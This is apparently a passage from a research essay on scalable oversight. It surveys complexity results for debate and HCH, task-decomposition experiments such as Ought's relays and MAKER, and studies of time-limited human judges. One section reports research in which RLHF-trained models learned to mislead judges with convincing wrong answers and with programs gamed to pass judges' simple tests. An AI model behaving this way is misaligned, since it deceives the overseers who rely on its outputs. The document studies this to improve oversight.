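Their first theorem concerns very short chains. A single chain can solve any such map if its length can grow as a fixed power of the number of towns. If each chain's length stays fixed as the map grows, a majority vote does little better than guessing on large maps, even if the number of chains grows as a fixed power of the number of towns. This is because adding a vote to a fixed number of layers still leaves a fixed number of layers. The proof assumes that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem that a program with very little memory can, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

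For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume the model can look up the neighbours of only one town at a time. Suppose the map consists of two separate roads of length 100, and the starting town is at one end of one of them. A chain with 99 look-ups can always find the right destination, but a chain with 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time, and a vote among a million such chains does no better. The reasoning in each short chain is correct, but it covers too little of the road to provide any information about the answer.

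Copies who can exchange messages could solve the same map quickly. Each copy is assigned one town and looks up its neighbours. It then asks the copies at those neighbours what lies beyond them, and so learns about the towns two stages away. The next exchange extends this to four stages, then eight, and after seven exchanges it has covered more than 100. The theorem therefore shows that voting can't replace a long chain, but it doesn't rule out replacing one with copies who exchange messages.

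Another theorem covers maps with many junctions, where each junction offers a short and a long route to the next one. A chain may look up only towns it has already reached. Suppose there are 1,000 junctions, and the two routes from each junction to the next have 10 and 20 stages. A chain with 22,000 look-ups can succeed at least 99 percent of the time, while one with 13,500 or fewer succeeds at most 50.06 percent of the time. Raising the shorter chains' success rate to two-thirds by majority vote would take about 150,000 of them, even if their errors were independent. With 2,000 junctions and twice as many look-ups for both the long and short chains, it would take about 500 billion. The number of short chains needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions, even though each is more than half as long as the long chain.

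Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that their look-up model has no direct theoretical backing, but it predicted the behaviour of small transformers they trained. On maps with five junctions, a transformer that had learned to explore and turn back at dead ends always found a valid route, while one that had learned only from shortest routes never did. When they sampled many answers from the second transformer on smaller maps, its success rate followed the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of answers and p is the chance of taking the shortest route by luck. That chance is one in 48 with three junctions and one in 768 with five. Three larger models with about 32 billion parameters needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and extra samples helped only after that. Once the chains were long enough, taking more samples was a more efficient way to improve than lengthening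 them further, so the best use of a fixed amount of compute may combine long chains with repeated sampling.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, consider a stronger limit that would apply even if the copies could talk to each other. They call a problem parallel if a network can solve it with a width that grows only as a fixed power of the input's length N and a number of layers that grows only as a fixed power of log N. For an input of a million symbols, that might mean 400 layers instead of a million steps. They call every other problem inherently serial. This definition is useful only if some problems that an ordinary program can solve quickly are inherently serial, which is also widely believed but unproved.

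One example from Liu and colleagues is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each black or white. Eight simple rules determine each new row from the one above it, and nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row without working through nearly all the rows before it. Predicting the positions of colliding billiard balls is similar, because an arrangement of balls can carry out any computation. Liu and colleagues also suspect that many mathematical questions are inherently serial, because even school arithmetic problems can require intermediate results that depend on earlier ones. This is weaker evidence, since a problem that someone solves in a long sequence of steps may also have a short solution.

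With exponentially many copies, even an inherently serial problem takes little time. If a calculation produces 100 yes-or-no results in sequence, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of results. Each list can go to its own group of copies, which checks all the steps at once, and only the correct list will pass. This method uses about 10³⁰ groups to save 100 steps, so even the team of 2¹⁰⁰ copies that Shah once imagined could not use it to skip many more than 100 steps.

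Liu and colleagues caution that their claims concern the hardest cases of a problem, and that many practical cases may divide well into parallel parts or allow an approximate answer. But they also construct decision problems in which even finding a nearly optimal choice of actions takes inherently serial work.

Experiments with language models give mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite measurements showing that longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting with the same number of tokens on four mathematics benchmarks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that voting could not match a long chain on tasks with many dependent steps, but describes voting as highly competitive in mathematics. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that separate attempts beat successive ones in mathematics and coding, mainly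 because they explore more varied solutions.

Longer reasoning may also be a sign of trouble. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several reasoning chains on the same mathematics question was more accurate than a randomly chosen one, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points. A model that gets lost will often keep writing. This is compatible with the theorems, which concern what a long chain makes possible, because a particular model may use the extra length badly.

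### What trees of copies can compute

A tree of copies is more powerful than a vote because the copies can use one another's answers. Complexity theory describes this power by grouping problems according to how the time and memory needed to solve them grow with the length n of the question. P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of n, such as n². PSPACE limits memory to a fixed power of n but allows exponentially many steps, such as 2ⁿ. EXP also allows exponentially many steps but sets no separate limit on memory. For a question of length 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The decidable problems are those for which some program always stops with the right answer, however long it takes.

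To apply this to oversight, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with H, an algorithm that can solve only problems in P, and gave the AI systems unlimited computing power. They then asked which problems H could supervise:

| What H does | Problems the arrangement can solve |
|---|---|
| Answers the question q directly | P |
| Checks an answer x that one AI system proposes | NP, where there is an x that H(q, x) accepts |
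| Judges an answer x and another system's objection y | Problems where there is an x that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y |
| Judges a debate whose number of turns may grow as a fixed power of n | PSPACE |
| Answers with the help of HCH | EXP |
| Answers with the help of HCH and pointers | All decidable problems |

Debate reaches PSPACE because every problem in that class can be written as a game with a limited number of turns. For example, the first player can force a win at Go if they have a move such that, for every reply, they have another move, and so on until they win. The number of possible games is enormous, but two perfect debaters only have to play one, and the judge needs to know the rules and count the score.

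Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, added the last two rows of the table in 2020. By his definition, a method reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, there is a strategy for H that makes any perfectly trained model give the right answer. He first proved that HCH without pointers reaches at least PSPACE. In that proof, each copy receives the full contents of a Turing machine's tape, carries out one step and passes the tape on, so the tape must be short enough to read. He later found a strategy that avoids this limit. It also works for recursive reward modelling, if the person can compare the agent's answer with the one the strategy would give.

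Suppose a Turing machine can solve the problem in at most T steps, where T may be exponentially large. The copies never see the whole tape and ask only about individual moments and cells:

1. The person at the top works out T from the length of the question and asks what state the machine is in after step T.
2. A copy who must describe the machine after step i asks for its state after step i − 1, the symbol under the head, and the symbols on either side. The copy looks up the machine's rule and reports the new state and the symbol now under the head.
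3. A copy who must name the symbol j cells from the head after step i first asks about the machine one step earlier, to find out which way the head then moved. The copy uses this to work out where the cell was before the move, and asks what it contained. If the head has just written to that cell, the rule gives the answer.
4. A copy who gets a question about step 0 reads the answer from the machine's starting position.

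Every question stays short because even a huge step number has few digits. A person can easily ask what happened at step 2¹⁰⁰, since that number has only 31 digits. However, the tree would have about 2¹⁰⁰ levels and would repeat most of its work, since copies in different branches ask the same questions. Tracing just 30 steps this way could take about 600 billion copies, whereas fewer than 1,000 would be enough if they could look up answers that others had already found.

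Pointers remove the remaining limit, because they let the tree run any program that eventually stops, as in Ought's construction.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves similar results for language models that can read only a limited amount of text, S tokens, at once. A model that keeps replacing its notes with a summary works much like Ought's relay. It can run for a very long time, but it can solve only problems that need no more than about S tokens of working memory, and the paper shows that no other way of managing a single running text does better. A model can instead call itself on smaller tasks and receive only the answers. If it can do this to any depth, it can solve every problem that takes up to about 2^S steps. The callers waiting at each level keep their own notes, so together they can store far more than any one of them can read.

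Yang and colleagues prove that the tree is no more powerful than the relay if the number of levels stays fixed as the problem grows. They also point out that calling copies doesn't help with an input that one copy must read in full.

### Serial time without shared memory

The example of the two roads of length 100 shows how a tree avoids the limit on independent copies. A million copies who vote independently after 49 look-ups each can only guess. But three copies can succeed by working in sequence. The first follows the road for 49 stages and reports where it stopped, the second continues from there, and the third finishes. This works because each later copy's question depends on the previous answer.

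A chain of dependent questions restores the serial time that the voters lacked, but that time still has to pass. If each copy takes 15 minutes, a chain of a thousand questions takes 250 hours, even if a billion other copies are available.

The tree does not restore memory in the same way. In the map example, the second copy needs only the name of the town where the first one stopped and the direction of travel, but a scientist who has spent six months on a problem may not be able to summarize that work as briefly.

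In Hubinger's strategy, a copy that needs to know what was in a particular tape cell asks other copies to work it out, so no copy has to remember the tape. A tree can therefore replace memory with repeated work whenever a person knows what to ask for. But someone who thinks for a long time may also remember things they would not have known to ask about. These theorems don't cover that case, because in the proofs H always knows which cell to ask about next.

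### What the theorems leave out

The results for debate and HCH assume that training produces an optimal model. One of Hubinger's readers objected that we can't build an optimal HCH model, because it would solve problems outside P, and we can't build machines that do that except in small cases. Arguments that HCH is safe usually concern the optimal model, so they don't establish that any model we could train is safe.

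The first premise concerns what is practical. A computer that took 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and twice as long if the question were one symbol longer. Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones. He didn't think this was necessarily bad for the methods, but it meant researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. Another reader still found the theorems reassuring, much as engineers may trust a training algorithm more if it has a proof of success under ideal conditions. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

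People also differ from the algorithm that stands in for them. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, even though nobody knows a fast method for large puzzles of this kind. But a person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Membership in P depends on how the work grows as a problem gets larger, while a person with 15 minutes can do only a limited amount of work.

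The algorithm never makes mistakes, either. If a tree relies on a million steps and each copy gets a step wrong 1 percent of the time, the final answer will almost certainly be unreliable. Giving each step to nine copies and taking the majority answer would leave about a 99 percent chance that every step was right, if the copies' errors were independent. Voting would not correct steps that most copies get wrong.

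The largest omission is how anyone finds the strategy. Like Ought's construction, Hubinger's proof starts with a program that already solves the problem, and it doesn't show that a person without such a program would discover one. One reader pointed out that printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem counts as easy in complexity theory, because a program that contains the proof can print it immediately.

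A bad division worsens results even on ordinary tasks. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with models that split up a long input and call themselves on the pieces. The models often recovered from a bad first split, but their first attempt still had an important effect on the final result. They chose better first splits and performed much better overall when their instructions included examples of how to divide such tasks.

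## What happens when people or models split a task into short pieces

The theorems about trees of copies assume a known way to divide the problem. To find out whether people or models can discover one themselves, researchers have to watch them attempt tasks. Ought began doing this in 2018 to test an idea it named factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* defines the term as solving difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture.

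### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment called Relay for Ought. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed a document of notes and a code editor to a player who had seen none of the earlier work. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Players needed both a mathematical idea and working code, and the website could confirm a correct answer immediately.

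At the end of the year, Ought (2018) reported that 98 people had signed up and spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 puzzles. They solved four of the puzzles. The organisers thought one of their players working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

This makes the relay look worse than it was, because most puzzles received little time. The average puzzle received seven attempts, or 70 minutes, and some people working alone would have needed longer. Fifteen puzzles received at most four attempts, or 40 minutes. Ought had not made a rigorous comparison, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person.

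In the relay on a puzzle called Prize Strings, players built quickly on each other's work and had the answer after three turns. On A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure. The longest relay had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. Its players made a lot of progress, but one line of the code still contained a mistake when the last player finished. The program had become too complicated for a newcomer to find the bug in ten minutes.

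One player later described joining a relay partway through. Sometimes they found a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and in a few cases they spent the whole ten minutes reading. The player compared this to returning to their own old project without good notes. The work went best when somebody had left a self-contained job. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

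When players get ten minutes each on a puzzle, they have to spend some of that time reading what earlier players did. A puzzle that needs 60 minutes of new work takes 12 players if each spends five minutes reading, and 60 if each spends nine. One of Christiano's commenters raised the same catching-up problem about scientists with ten minutes each.

Players found ways to reduce this problem. Some spent part of their turn simplifying the notes for the next person, wrote tests for parts of the program, or kept a list of jobs that were ready to start. But players usually needed several turns to stop trying to make as much personal progress as possible, and most played only a few. Their skill also varied a lot, and Ought noted that some could not have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time. We therefore can't tell from the failures how much dividing the work hurt performance. Ought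 began running relays with fixed teams to address this, but later decided not to continue the project.

### Reading questions in a tree

Ought also tested splitting questions into a tree of sub-questions, using web software called Mosaic. Over two months it held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of them, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw one small part of the problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or write sub-questions for others to answer.

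Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when the group divided them, or roughly 6 to 24 times as long. The groups finished only a few questions in their allotted hour. Ought was confident that they could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" so far. It also warned that the trials had probably not reached the most difficult part of the problem. Reading questions are easy in one respect, because everything needed to answer them is in a passage that one person can read in minutes.

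The sessions led Ought to change its method. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in giving them more time and instead limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full information and no time limit, who answer the sub-questions that Ought already expects people could divide further. This saves many hours, but the result depends on that expectation being right.

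Splitting a task was much easier when someone already had a procedure for it. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering program that records how a person handled each kind of question and repeats it. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a small formal language that can express any computation. After he had worked through two short expressions by hand, the program could evaluate every other expression without him. Elkins was following a standard method, so he did not have to invent one.

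### Early experiments with language models

Language models make such experiments easier, because a researcher can start a fresh copy for every piece of work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Raters could judge a higher-level summary by reading the summaries it was based on instead of the book. The results were generally sensible, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5 percent of books and often read like lists of events. As with the assistants who write notes on a novel, anything the first summaries leave out is unavailable to the model and the raters at later stages.

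EleutherAI, a group that researches open language models, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. One problem was (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, which is solved from the inside out: 1 − 3 = −2, −2 × 7 = −14, 9 − 14 = −5, and −5 × 6 = −30. On the simplest problems, GPT-3 was right 15 percent of the time when it answered at once and 66 percent when it wrote out each step. On problems nested two levels deeper, the figures were 2 percent and 17 percent. Padding the question with blank spaces, which gave GPT-3 extra computation, made its direct answers slightly worse, so extra computation alone did not explain the improvement.

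GPT-3 wrote all these steps in one continuous text. EleutherAI also tried a more tree-like method, in which separate queries identified the sub-problems and combined their answers. Accuracy was 22 percent at one level, 6 percent at two and 1 percent at three, compared with 3 percent or less for direct answers. On word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored 21 to 22 percent, about the same as guessing, whether or not it saw worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that these solutions skipped large conceptual steps. Later models are far better at arithmetic, but the steep decline with depth has a general cause.

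### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps that must all be right, and a worker gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finishing without a mistake is pⁿ. If p is 99 percent, the chance is 37 percent after 100 steps and 0.004 percent after 1,000. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, a worker would have to average only about one error per 1.4 million steps.

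Voting on each step can reduce the error rate enough to make this possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept asking for answers to a step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one and the votes are independent, it wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead, and reverse every vote. The reversed sequence puts the wrong answer k ahead. It contains k more wrong votes than right ones, so it is less likely than the original by a factor of (p / (1 − p))ᵏ. At 99 percent accuracy, this factor is 99ᵏ:

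| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that 100 steps are all right | Chance that 1,048,575 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.9999% | 98.9% |

Voting until one answer leads by four votes takes about 4.1 votes per step on average. The group therefore does roughly four times the work of one person, but it almost certainly completes a task that one person would almost certainly fail.

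The workers have to vote on each step separately. If each worker instead completed 1,000 steps alone before the vote, only one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely right. The total work needed grows exponentially with the number of steps each worker does between votes. With a vote after every step, it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

Voting fails on any step where most workers give the same wrong answer, and one such step is enough to ruin a million-step task.

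### A million moves by small agents

Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER to test this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player must move one disk at a time and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading language models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

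MAKER gives every move to a new agent, which is a separate call to a language model. The agent receives a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the last move, and returns the next move and the new position. One well-known strategy is to alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Someone following this strategy doesn't need to know how the disks reached their current position, apart from the last move.

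The agents were copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The system required a lead of three votes, so it made more than three million calls. It completed the puzzle without an error.

The agents' mistakes were not fully independent. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, independent mistakes would have made the first two votes both wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often until the system began discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and it kept writing. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

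MAKER is a relay like Ought's, but each agent needs only the position of 20 disks and the last move, while Ought's players had to work out from pages of notes what earlier players had been thinking. MAKER's agents also voted on each move before passing it on, whereas Ought's players could pass a faulty line of code to one another for hours.

The experiment tested only whether agents can carry out a plan. Meyerson and colleagues call this "execution" and distinguish it from the "insight" needed to devise the plan, which they supplied themselves. They note that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and that they chose it because the correct move at each step is known. Adding agents can't speed up the solution much, because each move depends on the position left by the previous one.

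### Groups of agents on less orderly tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small groups on tasks that require searching for information and reacting to what they find. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some groups, the members worked separately and their answers were simply joined. Other groups had a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did both. To keep the comparison fair, a single agent got more rounds than each group member.

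The results, averaged over the models, depended far more on the task than on the number of agents:

| Task | Success of one agent | Best type of group | Worst type of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

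Differences of a point or two mean little, especially for the command-line and software tasks, where each combination of model and arrangement attempted only 20 problems. The gains in finance and the losses in planning are too large to attribute to chance.

In the finance task, one agent could read news and regulators' reports while another read company filings and a third looked at the business itself. A coordinator then combined their findings. An agent working alone had to do all of this one step at a time and tended to cover each source less thoroughly.

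In the planning task, an agent has to make objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into position and crafted the wall. A group assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to another and crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. Every member of the group also has to keep track of which materials are left after each move.

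Kim and colleagues gave these two tasks almost the same score for complexity, so complexity alone doesn't predict whether a group will help. Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination took just as much work.

The study is sometimes a poor guide to amplification because it fixes the total amount of work. An HCH tree has no such limit, and each copy gets its full 15 minutes however many others there are. In the study, agents in a larger group had fewer rounds each and used some of them on messages. The losses in planning therefore show that a few agents with less time each do worse than one agent with more, but they don't show how a much larger group would do without this limit.

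Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors multiply 17.2 times when agents work separately and 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often agents give wrong answers. Overall, groups failed at most about 1.3 times as often as single agents, and error multiplication did not help predict performance once the analysis included the other measures of coordination.

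### Models that choose their own division

A recursive language model decides for itself how to split a task. In *Recursive Language Models*, the model works in a programming environment that stores a long input as a variable, much like one of Ought's pointers. It writes code to search the text and call further models.

In one test, GPT-5 could easily read the whole list of questions it was given, but the task required comparing nearly every pair of them. It scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, and 44 with the programming environment but no calls to further models. One level of calls raised the score to 58, and three levels raised it to 76.

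Extra levels didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 23 on the same test with one level of calls and 21 with three. On a related test, its score fell from 48 to 32. It often made errors in its code, and each further call was another chance to make one. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, reports similar problems, including redundant calls, badly formatted answers and very long delays.

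Dividing a task this way can also help a model learn. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models with access to all earlier work and others with access to only the current sub-problem. With enough training examples, both groups did equally well on new problems of the kind they had trained on. On somewhat longer problems, the models with full access failed, while those with limited access remained accurate.

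The models that saw everything had learned shortcuts. Suppose a model has to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit each time. The results are 4, 6 and 7. If the answer to an inner step often equals the final answer in the training examples, a model that can see the inner step may learn to copy that answer. A model that sees only "add 1 to 6" can't do this, so it has to learn addition. Hiding the larger problem from a worker can therefore help, provided that the sub-problem contains everything needed to solve it. In these experiments it did, because the researchers had built the training examples from problems they had already divided.

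### Who supplies the division

*Recursive Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on how much it matters who divides the problem. The test was a set of long problems made of parts that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 tried them alone, then as a recursive model, and finally as a recursive model with hints from the researchers about how to divide the problems:

| Subject | Alone | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
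|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 26% | 6% | 32% |
| All subjects | 39% | 51% | 66% |

In chess and logic, the model found a good approach without help, although some of the improvement probably came from being able to run code. In mathematics and computer science, it did much worse when it divided problems itself than when it left them whole. It did better with hints than without them, so it was able to solve the sub-problems but had not found them on its own.

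This fits the other experiments. Tasks divided well when their parts were obvious from the start, as in financial analysis, or when a short record contained all the progress so far, as in the Towers of Hanoi. They divided badly when each worker had to understand most of what earlier workers had done. People had supplied the plan in advance for the longest error-free chain of work. Workers who had to decide how to divide the task themselves managed it in finance, logic and chess, but often failed in programming puzzles and mathematics. Yudkowsky also expects short-lived workers to fail in mathematics, and GPT-5.2's results there fit Wentworth's claim that good divisions are hard to find quite well.

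A worse-than-usual split doesn't have to stand if other workers can reject it. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test this with a more general version of MAKER, in which some agents propose ways to split a problem in two and others vote for the best proposal. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. But schoolchildren learn a standard way to split up that task, so agents trained on human writing have probably seen it many times. On an unsolved research problem, the voters would have to recognise a good split before anyone knew whether it would lead to a solution.

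## How far short human judgments fall below longer ones

Ought's relay players each had ten minutes to contribute to a puzzle. People who provide human feedback often have about as long to judge an AI system's finished work. Researchers have tested whether people who can't judge correctly in that time do better with more time or with help from another AI system.

### Forty seconds or an hour with a story

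One of the clearest comparisons comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test. Paid writers composed multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. One group of readers saw a question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords and five more seconds to choose. Another group read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it with no time limit, which took them 50 to 60 minutes.

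On half of the 6,737 questions in the final set, most of the timed readers chose a wrong answer. Three new readers answered a sample of 367 questions without a time limit. Their majority answer was correct on 93.5 percent of the sample, and on 89.1 percent of the questions that most timed readers got wrong.

The payments give a rough idea of how individuals did. Timed readers earned 20 cents for each correct answer and averaged $1.03 over ten questions, so they got about five right. Someone who guessed would get two or three. Untimed readers earned a bonus on about 16 questions out of 20, which required both answering correctly and agreeing with the majority about whether the question was clear.

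The test probably exaggerates how much accuracy people usually lose by hurrying, because the writers were paid extra for questions that timed readers got wrong and untimed readers got right. The official answer was also the majority choice of the writer and the untimed readers, so the 93.5 percent partly measures agreement among careful readers.

An hour for 20 questions is about three minutes per question. The untimed readers could answer that quickly because they had read the story and remembered it from one question to the next. People answering short queries don't have this advantage. Giving someone an hour for a single question would restore it, but each answer would take 20 times as long.

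Most of the difficult questions needed a few paragraphs of the text at most. Untimed readers said that a difficult question needed at least a third of the text 26 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for easy questions. Someone who hadn't read the story would not know which paragraphs mattered, so an honest assistant who pointed to them might make up for much of the reader's lack of time.

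### Judging answers that a model has learned to defend

Nobody was trying to mislead the readers in that test. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models trained to win approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. The models they tested were small and are now several generations old.

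Wen and colleagues reduced the story questions to two options and gave each of 35 freelancers three minutes to decide which answer was right. The freelancers could see the story, the model's choice and its argument. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. The judges saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

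Training raised the share of answers that judges approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. The story model trained twice, once with a reward model based on earlier judgments of arguments about stories and once with one based on general ratings of chatbots:

| Task and source of reward | Time limit | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
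|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 3 minutes | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

After training, the judges' error rate on the stories was close to the 50 percent expected from flipping a coin. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds instead of 540).

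The programs show how a time limit can help a model mislead people. In a pilot study, judges relied on two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests per problem. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a judge wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's passed 58 percent. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, which made them harder to understand by reading.

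Wen and colleagues did not show the same outputs to judges with an hour, so we don't know how many of these mistakes more time would have prevented. The training rewards did not come from people working under these time limits either. One reward model learned from judges with no time limit, and another from visitors to a chatbot comparison website, who may spend only a minute on each rating. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, which for the stories meant agreement with untimed readers, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

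Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that errors in the training code caused much of the effect. The code cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models did not receive the stories at all. Training could therefore reward arguments for being convincing but had little way to reward them for being true. When the researchers corrected these errors in the version with general chatbot ratings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

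The critics did not repeat the human study or retest the other two versions. They accept that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Their criticism affects the measurements of the judges less. However the model came to argue so well, people with the story in front of them and three minutes to use it approved about two-thirds of its wrong answers.

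### Twenty minutes of online research

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. The researchers thought that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and offered a less encouraging explanation for some of the results. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 versus 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

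Suppose a person knows the answer to 40 percent of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 70 percent of which are right. Together they score 82 percent, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. If the model is also right 70 percent of the time overall, the pair scores higher than either would alone, even though the person never checks the model's answers. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. On story questions, where people had five minutes and could not already know the answer, the number of messages made no significant difference.

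Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They were right 69 percent of the time, below the 75 percent the model scored alone. A group who also read a short argument for each possible answer scored 73 percent.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read an answer from GPT-4. They knew that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any other AI system. Half also received a list of points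 to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The people with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants did 16 hours of research each, about 1,700 hours in total, but were no more accurate than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers, which were right 75 percent of the time.

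Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so reading and research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But many treated not finding contradictory evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that nothing they found had specifically disputed the AI, so they could only conclude that it was correct. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

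The list may have failed because it was not very good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Expert judges might also have made better use of the 20 minutes. Someone who knows no surgery may need months of study to recognise what is missing from a plausible explanation, so an increase from three minutes to twenty is small by comparison. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates with several turns.

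### What debates and critiques add

Debate has done better, but usually against an easier comparison called consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Several experiments in 2023 and 2024 made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would be right half the time. Judges who heard a debate did better than judges who had only the adviser.

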